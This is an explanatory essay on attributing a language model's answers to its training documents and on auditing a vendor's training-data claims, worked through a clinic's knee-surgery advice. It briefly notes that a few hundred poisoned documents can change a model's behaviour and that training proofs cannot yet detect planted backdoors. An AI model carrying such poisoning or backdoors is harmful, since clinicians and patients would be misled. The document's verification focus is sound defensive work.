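In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions by retraining a model. They first trained a small GPT-2-style model on English Wikipedia and selected 3,221 facts whose two names, such as Paris and France, occurred together at least ten times. The model knew about 660 of these facts (20.5 percent). They then removed every sentence they could find that contained both names from a known fact, as well as sentences that contained only one of the names if that name was not too common. They trained a second model from scratch on the remaining text.

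The second model got 261 of the known facts wrong but still got about 400 right, so removing the text that states a fact doesn't always stop a model from answering correctly. The questions listed possible answers, so the model may have guessed some from patterns in the names, and the search probably missed some sentences.

For the 261 facts that did depend on the removed sentences, the researchers looked at the ten sentences that each influence method ranked highest. At best, 26 percent of these sentences contained both names. In a second collection of text, which had only 52 such facts, the best figure was 35 percent. With K-FAC, the most consistent of the three methods overall, 66 percent of the top-ranked sentences contained only one of the names. Very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." often ranked highly because the methods scale every gradient to the same length, which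 gives a single name in a short sentence a lot of weight.

The methods did much better on some points of grammar. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top results contained the right construction. Influence functions can therefore find relevant text, but they seem particularly weak at tracing facts. The models were small and the researchers trained each one only once, so the percentages may differ for a model like the clinic's.

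### Why many copies of a fact hide its source

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) came closer to the clinic's situation. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source of those facts. Some documents taught the model that a made-up function always returns a certain value, and others taught it arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. The researchers then varied one factor at a time.

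TRAK identified the right document about 90 percent of the time when each function had one document. When each function had 50 differently worded documents, TRAK's top 50 results included fewer than 10 percent of the right ones. The score for EK-FAC, another influence method, fell from 70 to 45 percent. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero. BM25 did well throughout because each function had a unique name to search for.

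Yu and colleagues traced the failures to individual tokens. Only a few tokens in a document state the fact, and averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual loss makes this worse. For a token that the model predicts with probability *p*,

∇(−ln p) = (1 − p) ∇(−ln[p / (1 − p)]).

At *p* = 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* is 0.01, so the words the model has learned best contribute almost nothing to the score. The researchers removed this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1 to 100 percent. Across the whole benchmark, the average gains for six methods ranged from 35 to 72 percentage points.

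They also tried the corrected loss on Akyürek and colleagues' real facts. They removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Its accuracy fell by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent when they chose the documents using the ordinary loss. Restricting the score to ten tokens made little difference here, so the best number of tokens probably depends on the documents.

Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues that had similar trouble with whole documents. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the most influence on toxic answers reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Penalising small groups of influential tokens during pretraining reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten.

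If the clinic wrote 10,000 documents about the new knee advice, it should expect the same difficulty, and knowing which of them taught the model wouldn't be useful anyway. It should label each synthetic document with the reference number of its source guideline, then score or remove all of a guideline's documents together.

### Following a document through training

Trajectory-based methods, which include TracIn, use the course of training as well as its result. They estimate what would have happened if one document had been missing from one training step:

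effect ≈ η ∇L(q)ᵀ [ Π (I − η_t H_t) ] ∇L(z),

where η is the learning rate at that step. The bracket contains one factor for each later step, and together these factors describe how further training preserves or shrinks the document's original push on the weights.

The formula assumes that training uses plain gradient descent. Most developers use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for every weight separately. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW and published it in May. To test it, they left single examples out of single steps, reran the rest of the training and compared the estimates with the true effects. These are some of the rank correlations:

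| Model and training | Learning rate | Assuming plain descent | Allowing for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The remaining errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the document. Estimates for the clinic's guidelines, which came last, should therefore be more accurate than estimates for a web page from early in pretraining. This makes it harder for the clinic to compare the two, since a web page could get a low score just because so much training came after it.

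### Whether the knee advice came from the guideline

If the base model doesn't already recommend standing the next day, the clinic can fine-tune another copy of it without the knee guideline and everything written from that guideline, replacing those documents with the same amount of text on other subjects. These results are invented:

| Model | Probability of recommending the next day |
|---|---|
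| Base model | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on all the guidelines | 80% |
| Fine-tuned without the knee guideline | 15% |

Here nearly all the increase depends on the guideline. If the last figure were 70 percent, other documents, perhaps the physiotherapy guidelines, would have been enough to teach the model the advice. The clinic should train each version several times, with the documents in a different random order each time, because a difference of a few points could be chance.

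Even with the first result, pretraining could still have contributed to the answer. The base model already gave the new advice a tenth of the time, so it may have learned the advice from newer web pages, and fine-tuning on the guideline may only have made it the usual answer. Settling this would require a base model pretrained without those pages. The next best option is to find the pages in the pretraining data and estimate their influence alongside the guideline's.

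Tracing an answer back to training documents requires both the pretraining and fine-tuning datasets. A tool that searches only the guidelines can return only guidelines, so its results will always seem to confirm that the answer came from a trusted source. Tracing also requires checkpoints from pretraining. By the end of training, the gradient for a well-learned fact is close to zero, and the final weights give little indication of which documents the model learned it from. With earlier checkpoints, researchers can measure the gradients while the model was still learning the fact. For trajectory-based methods, the clinic would also need the learning rates, AdamW's running averages and a record of which documents the model trained on at each step.

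Few developers publish their full training data. A clinic that wants to trace answers could build on an open model such as OLMo, whose training data is public. OLMoTrace works for any model whose provider has the full training data, so the clinic could add its guidelines to the index of OLMo's training data and search both.

### Tracing with limited access

With most open-weight models, the clinic has the weights but not the pretraining data. It can still compare its model with the base model and retrain with one guideline left out. It can also collect web pages from which the base model might have learned about the operation and test each one with a tail-patch.

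Another method compares two copies of a model. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, made one copy slightly more likely to produce a given output and the other slightly less likely, then ranked training texts by how much the loss on each differed between the copies. To check the ranking, they removed between 20 and 100 top-ranked passages from a small collection of literature and retrained the model. Its loss on the output rose more than when they removed passages chosen by BM25 or TrackStar, though they tested only a handful of outputs. In a separate tail-patch test on Wikipedia text, BM25's top passage had a larger effect than the top passage from their method.

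The method doesn't need a gradient for every candidate page, so the clinic could test thousands of pages with little compute. Both this method and a tail-patch show only that a page and the answer are closely connected in the model. They can't show that the page was in the pretraining data, which membership inference tries to determine.

The clinic can also test the model on facts that have only one possible source. Its referral codes appear nowhere on the web, so a model that gives them correctly more often than chance must have learned them from the clinic's documents. The clinic could also put an invented form number in the training text for the knee guideline and later ask the model for it. A correct answer would show that the model had learned something from that guideline, though the model might still have learned about walking the next day from the web.

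A doctor who can only chat with a finished product can find out much less. Searching a public dataset such as OLMo's shows whether the advice is common in web text, but not what this product's model trained on. If the company names its base model and that model is available, the doctor can ask both the same question and compare the answers. Asking the product where it learned something is not a useful test, because the model writes that answer like any other and may name a guideline that was never in its training data.

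## Checking a developer's claim about its training data

If the clinic decides to buy a model instead of building one, a vendor might offer it a medical model "trained only on ten million vetted medical documents". This claim means that the vendor trained the model on those documents and on nothing else. How much of it the clinic can check depends on what the vendor will share. If the clinic has only the product, it can only run statistical tests on the model's behaviour. If the vendor shares its records, the clinic can also inspect the documents, and if the vendor cooperates fully, the clinic can check that training on those documents produced the model's weights.

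### Testing the product from outside

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given text was in its training data. The tester calculates a score for the text and predicts that the developer trained on it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is based on the model's loss on the text, since training on a text lowers its loss. The Zlib method divides the loss by the text's compressed file size, so that text isn't flagged just because it is repetitive. Both methods need the probability the model gave each token, which many commercial products don't reveal.

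In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 such methods on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They matched training texts with outside texts of similar quality, date and wording, and rejected any outside text that shared 20 percent or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. They report the AUC, the chance that a random training text gets a higher score than a random outside text. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best methods averaged only 0.68. Zlib, one of these, averaged 0.59 on pretraining text and did best on sets of school mathematics problems. Detection improved as the models grew from 1 to 13 billion weights, but not beyond that.

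An AUC of 0.68 is too low for an audit. If the scores of training texts and outside texts follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of outside texts catches only about 16 percent of training texts. If the clinic tests 1,000 forum pages and the vendor trained on 100 of them, the test would correctly flag about 16 pages and wrongly flag about 45.

The comparison texts also have to be well matched. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42. Some older benchmarks compared Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, so a method could do well just by telling old text from new. The clinic would make a similar mistake if it compared journal articles with forum posts, because a medical model may predict journal articles more easily, even those it never trained on.

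Fine-tuning also makes it harder to tell whether a model was trained on a particular document. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training on a specialised subject lowers the loss on its technical terms, even in texts the model hasn't seen. Averaging the loss over a whole document can hide the much smaller signal that the model saw it. The paper recommends looking instead for a few short stretches with unusual losses.

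Even a method that detects something real may point to the wrong document. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that membership inference tests often flag examples that resemble the training data but were not part of it. They imagine an auditor using such a test in court to show that a company trained on sensitive data. The company could discredit the auditor by showing that the test also flags similar examples it never used. The clinic would face the same objection because so much of the text in patient leaflets is copied from other leaflets.

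### Why a membership test is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a better detector wouldn't fully solve this. To convince a third party, the accuser has to show that the test would rarely give a positive result if the developer had not used the text. Measuring that rate requires models trained in the same way but without the text. Nobody outside the company knows the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model without one text costs too much. Testing the model on other texts isn't an adequate substitute, because the disputed text may be easier to predict than they are.

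Zhang and colleagues suggest three sounder kinds of evidence. The first uses canaries, which are random strings that the owner of a text plants in it before anyone can train on it. A guideline publisher could generate 1,000 random reference codes, print one in a guideline and keep the other 999 secret. If a model never trained on the guideline, the chance that it would assign the printed code a higher probability than all the others is 1 in 1,000. This false-positive rate is exact because the publisher chose the code at random. The second kind, watermarking, works similarly but spreads a hidden random pattern through the text. The third is extraction, where the model reproduces a passage too long and specific to be a coincidence.

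All three can prove an inclusion claim, or at least that the text reached the model, possibly through someone else's copy. They can also disprove an exclusion claim. If the vendor's model recites three paragraphs from a patient forum, the vendor did not train it only on vetted medical documents. But failing to extract anything is weak evidence of a clean training set, since models can learn from text without being able to recite it.

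A developer may also be able to dispute a true accusation that it trained on a particular text. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) introduces the "proof of repudiation", in which a developer shows that the same model could have come from data without the disputed text. The developer builds an alternative training history by replacing the batches that contained the text with others that change the weights in almost the same way. If two different datasets can produce the same weights, no one can tell from the weights alone which one the developer used.

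### Sampling the documents

A vendor that opens its records makes a different kind of check possible. The clinic can draw documents at random from the ten million and have someone read them. If a share *q* of the corpus is unsuitable, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents contains no unsuitable ones is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If a random sample of *n* documents is clean, the largest share of documents in the full training set that could contradict the developer's claim, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3/*n*. For 3,000 clean documents, that is about 0.1 percent, or 10,000 documents in ten million. Lowering the limit to 100 documents would take a clean sample of about 300,000. Research on data poisoning has found that a few hundred planted documents can be enough to change a model's behavior, even when the rest of its training data is enormous.

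The calculation assumes that the readers catch every unsuitable document. If they miss 30 percent of them, the limit for a sample of 3,000 documents rises to about 14,000 unsuitable documents in the corpus. The clinic also has to decide what "unsuitable" means. A ten-year-old guideline from a respected hospital comes from a vetted source but may give outdated advice, such as six weeks on crutches. If the vendor trained on some documents ten times and others once, the clinic should make the repeated documents ten times as likely to be sampled.

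Searching is better than sampling when the clinic knows what it is looking for, because it can search the whole corpus for the name of the knee operation and read every result. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright law, points out that finding an exact copy in a dataset is straightforward in principle, but finding altered copies is computationally hard. The clinic's search would miss a leaflet that uses a different name for the operation.

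The vendor should commit to its list of documents before the clinic chooses the sample. It can do so with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document's text. Changing a single character of the text produces a completely different hash. The vendor hashes every document, combines the hashes into one and gives that final hash to the clinic. The clinic then picks its random numbers. If the vendor removes an embarrassing document after that, the final hash will change.

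After all this, the clinic knows a good deal about a collection of files, but it still has only the vendor's word that the model was trained on them.

### Checking that the documents produced the weights

A proof of training data is a protocol that lets a developer convince a checker that the stated data produced a given set of weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the idea and a set of tests. In their method, the developer must give the checker the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints.

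Before training, the developer hashes every document and combines the hashes with a random number *r* to produce a seed:

s = H( H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_n) ∘ r ),

where H is the hash function and ∘ joins the pieces end to end. The seed determines both the random starting weights and the order of the documents. This blocks two ways of cheating. A dishonest developer could otherwise claim that training "started" from weights very close to the finished model, or choose an order of documents that happens to push the weights where it wants them. With the seed, changing one character in one document produces a different start and a different order, which won't match the checkpoints.

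The developer then trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way. Afterwards the checker picks a stretch between two checkpoints, repeats the training on the documents listed for it, and compares the result with the developer's. If W₀ is the checkpoint at the start of the stretch, W₁ the reported one at the end and Ŵ₁ the checker's own, the error is

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖ / ½( ‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖ ).

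This measure divides the disagreement by the average distance the weights moved. The ratio is never exactly zero because repeating the same training run on real hardware gives slightly different results, so the checker has to allow a small tolerance.

Repeating the whole of pretraining would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues also devised a cheap test for every stretch. It relies on the fact that a model briefly overfits to whatever it has just trained on. They define memorisation of a document *d* as

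M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d.

When a developer trains on a set of documents, M for those documents jumps at the next checkpoint and then slowly falls. The jump is missing if the developer invented the checkpoint.

The same measurement can reveal whether the developer skipped some of the listed documents. The checker finds the range that contains the lowest 10 percent of jumps among held-out documents. If 10 percent of the listed documents also fall in that range, the listed documents look like ones the model never saw. If only 2 percent do, the developer skipped at most about 2/10, or 20 percent, of the listed documents.

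Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, and on published Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. The new tests used 1 percent of the documents in each stretch of training and added only 1.3 percent to the computation needed for training. They detected faked histories that joined two training runs, because signs that the model had memorized the earlier documents suddenly disappeared. They also detected checkpoints made by averaging two real ones.

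Secret additions are much harder to catch. The memorisation test can't find them, because the checker doesn't have the undisclosed documents to test. Repeating the stretch of training that contains them does reveal them, and in one experiment it exposed a stretch with 5 percent extra text from a different source. But the GPT-2 run had 18 stretches, and a checker who repeats two at random has only an 11 percent chance of including the altered one. Large additions cause an unusual jump in the weights, so the checker knows where to look, but a modest amount of extra text in a few stretches would go undetected, as would, probably, a few hundred forum pages about knees. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors.

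The method therefore works better for checking claims that a dataset was used than claims that it was not. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem how to verify that a developer did not use a given dataset.

Fine-tuning runs are often small enough that the checker can skip these shortcuts and repeat the whole run. A LoRA run on the clinic's own 140 million tokens, for example, would be cheap to repeat. If the vendor's run was of a similar size and the vendor trusted an independent auditor with its data, the auditor could download the same base model, repeat the run, and compare both the weights and the answers.

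### Proofs that keep the data secret

Some vendors can't show anyone their data because it contains patients' records or licensed articles. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for this situation, since they let one party convince another that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. However, zero-knowledge systems with similar descriptions can prove very different things.

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, describe a system in which an authority, such as a hospital, signs a description of an approved dataset. The vendor fine-tunes a base model, calculates the change in each layer's weights, ΔW, and multiplies it by a vector *v* derived from the signed description:

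B = ⟨ΔW, v⟩.

The vendor then proves that the signature is valid, that B is correct and that ΔW really is the difference between the tuned and base weights. The proof also covers the user's question and the model's answer, so the vendor can't reuse it for another conversation. Namazi and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples, with the cryptography running on a laptop. They report proving times of about a second in one place and 122 seconds in another. (They also give the same three timings for adding layers and for adding datasets, so at least one set is probably a mistake.)

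They say that a valid proof shows the model learned from the approved data, but it shows only that the vendor had a signed dataset, because none of these steps involves training. A vendor could obtain a signed set of guidelines, fine-tune the model on forum posts instead, and calculate B from the resulting ΔW, and every equation would still hold. The formal security analysis doesn't count this as forgery, because it defines forgery as using a description the authority never signed.

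To prove the training itself, a vendor has to prove every step. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduces a system that does this for LoRA, covering the calculation of the loss, the gradients and the updates. The paper reports that it works on models with billions of weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a public base model and a hashed dataset. For each step, the vendor proves that the batch came from the dataset and that the update followed the declared rules. The system then combines thousands of these small proofs into one. It can enforce quotas too, such as a limit on how many documents of a certain kind the vendor may use.

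Akgül and colleagues report that proving each training step took 16.8 seconds with LoRA matrices of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16, using texts of 2,048 tokens. Checking the final proof took under 200 milliseconds. At their batch size of 64 texts, one pass over 140 million tokens would take about 1,070 steps, or about five hours of proving at rank 8.

These times look surprisingly low. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes per training step for VGG-11, an old and fairly small image network. The paper's own system took 41 to 59 seconds to prove only the main operations of running, not training, a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights on 512 tokens. LoRA changes fewer weights, but the proof still has to cover a calculation through the whole model. Until someone else reproduces the result on a named model of useful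 size, the clinic shouldn't assume that a vendor could produce such a proof in an afternoon.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation that training proofs require by having the vendor prove its model's test scores instead. The vendor first commits to its weights by publishing a kind of fingerprint of them. The auditor chooses the test texts only after that, and the vendor proves how the committed model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-weight model, and checking took less than half a second. The clinic could use this to run its knee questions on a secret model, confident that the vendor hadn't prepared a special version for the test, but a good score would not show what the vendor trained the model on.

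| System | What the vendor proves | Tested on | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namazi and colleagues | An authority signed the dataset, and the weights changed by a stated amount | Llama 3.1 8B, 800 examples | About 1 or 122 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | Each LoRA update used the committed dataset and followed the declared rules | LoRA ranks 8 and 16 | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues | The finished model gets a stated score on chosen texts | Models of up to 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the largest, main operations only |

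### Letting the hardware vouch for the training

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can sign a statement, called an attestation, about which program it ran. A vendor could train its model inside one and give the clinic a signed record of who supplied the data and how the training went. This takes far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, because the hardware runs the training directly and doesn't have to express every multiplication in cryptographic form.

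*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, August 2026) reviews the state of the technology. In their example, several hospitals send encrypted records to a protected environment, which releases only the finished model and an attestation of its origins. But attackers have repeatedly found side channels, which let them infer secrets from things like timing. Workloads that move a lot of data also run slowly. Hospitals that pool records today mostly rely on ordinary secure cloud services, contracts and privacy rules. Allen and colleagues expect attestation to supplement these as it matures.

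With attestation, the clinic has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever operates the machine. The clinic also learns only where the data came from. A signed record can show that a document came from a hospital's website, but the hospital's advice may still be wrong.

The clinic also needs to know that the model answering its doctors is the one the auditor checked, because the vendor might later switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone. Allen and colleagues describe a check in which the vendor commits to its weights in advance and, for each answer, to the activity of the whole network. The checker picks one output at random and follows a path back through the layers, comparing the numbers at each step. The check adds only milliseconds, and it works because models that behave differently also differ internally. It doesn't yet protect against a vendor that fabricates the whole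 record.

### The weights that fine-tuning started from

Even a perfect proof of fine-tuning covers only the step from the base model to the product. It can establish that the vendor used only the vetted documents in that step, but the calculation doesn't include the pretraining data. The proof for a product built on Llama 3 would look the same if Meta had pretrained Llama 3 entirely on patient forums.

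Namazi and colleagues criticise retrieval systems for this gap, but their own system has it too, because it treats the base model as given. Akgül and colleagues likewise begin from a "public initialization", but someone can know exactly which weights a vendor started from without knowing what data those weights were trained on.

Choi and colleagues' protocol covers training from the start, since the seed generates the starting weights. It can also handle several rounds of training, with a new seed for each dataset. To support the word "only" in the vendor's claim, the record would have to cover every stage of training from random weights onward, as well as any other model that wrote or filtered training text.

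The vendor could instead build on a base model with open data, which would let it show the clinic all of the training data. Shi and colleagues found that, among the open models they considered, only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 came with complete access to the data from every stage. But OLMo 2's published data includes a large collection of web pages, so the records would show that the exclusion claim was false. The vendor could then make a more modest claim that the clinic can check, for instance that it fine-tuned a web-trained model on vetted documents and searched the web data for advice on particular operations.

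In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a public trust that would collect web text, license it to commercial developers, and verify that participating developers had trained on nothing else. They expected to need regulation and financial incentives as well as technical checks. A medical version of the trust could hold guidelines and journals along with the general text that a usable assistant needs.

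### What the law lets a buyer check

Regulators can demand records that a customer can't. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, announced a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98 percent accuracy and said it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing, and was 53 percent accurate on general text in independent testing. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making such accuracy claims without reliable evidence and requires it to keep that evidence.

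The case shows that a false description of training data can help make an advertisement deceptive. But the FTC doesn't approve claims in advance, so the clinic can learn very little from the absence of a case against a vendor. The test results mattered as much as the training data, and a customer can run tests without a subpoena.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission released a template for these summaries in July 2025. The template covers the main public datasets, any use of licensed, user or synthetic data, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Larger companies must list the top 10 percent of domains by volume. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

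A summary like this can quickly disprove an exclusion claim. If the vendor's base model has a summary that lists thousands of websites, the product as a whole did not learn only from vetted medical documents. But a summary can't prove an exclusion claim, because a small patient forum may fall outside the top 10 percent and individual pages aren't listed. The fine-tuning may also be missing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and the clinic's own fine-tuning would use far less.

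California's Assembly Bill 2013 is more useful for fine-tuned products. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, including by fine-tuning that materially changes a system's performance. Developers must post a high-level summary on their websites that includes the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, any use of synthetic data and when the data was collected. The collection period may be the most useful item for the clinic, because it can show that a corpus predates the new knee guideline.

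The California law took effect on 1 January 2026. Shortly before that, xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block it, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give up trade secrets. The law sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on the state's general rules against unfair competition. The law requires only summaries, which a customer can compare with a vendor's advertising but can't check against the model's weights.

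### Questions for the vendor

The clinic should ask for the answers in writing. Most vendors won't offer any of the proofs described above, but a written statement can become part of the contract, and the clinic can then hold the vendor responsible if the statement is false.

| Question | What a good answer would establish |
|---|---|
| Does "trained on" mean pretraining, fine-tuning or search? | Which claim the vendor is making |
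| Which base model and version did you start from? | Whether "only" can be true of the whole model, and which model the clinic should use for comparison |
| Did another model write or filter any of the training text? | Whether web content could have entered indirectly |
| Can we sample the documents, after you give us a hash of the full list? | An upper limit on the share of unsuitable documents in the list |
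| What is the newest document, and how did you remove outdated ones? | Whether the corpus could contain the current advice |
| Can an independent auditor repeat the fine-tuning? | That the listed documents and the named base model produce these weights, apart from differences too small to detect |
| How will we know if you change the model? | Whether the audit still applies to the answers doctors receive |
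| Can we test the model with search switched off, alongside its base model? | What the weights contribute, and whether fine-tuning changed it |

The last question deserves the most time. A vendor could answer all the others well and still sell a model that recommends six weeks on crutches, because training records show only what the model was trained on. If the vendor allows only one check, the clinic should choose this one and ask about its twelve reversals.
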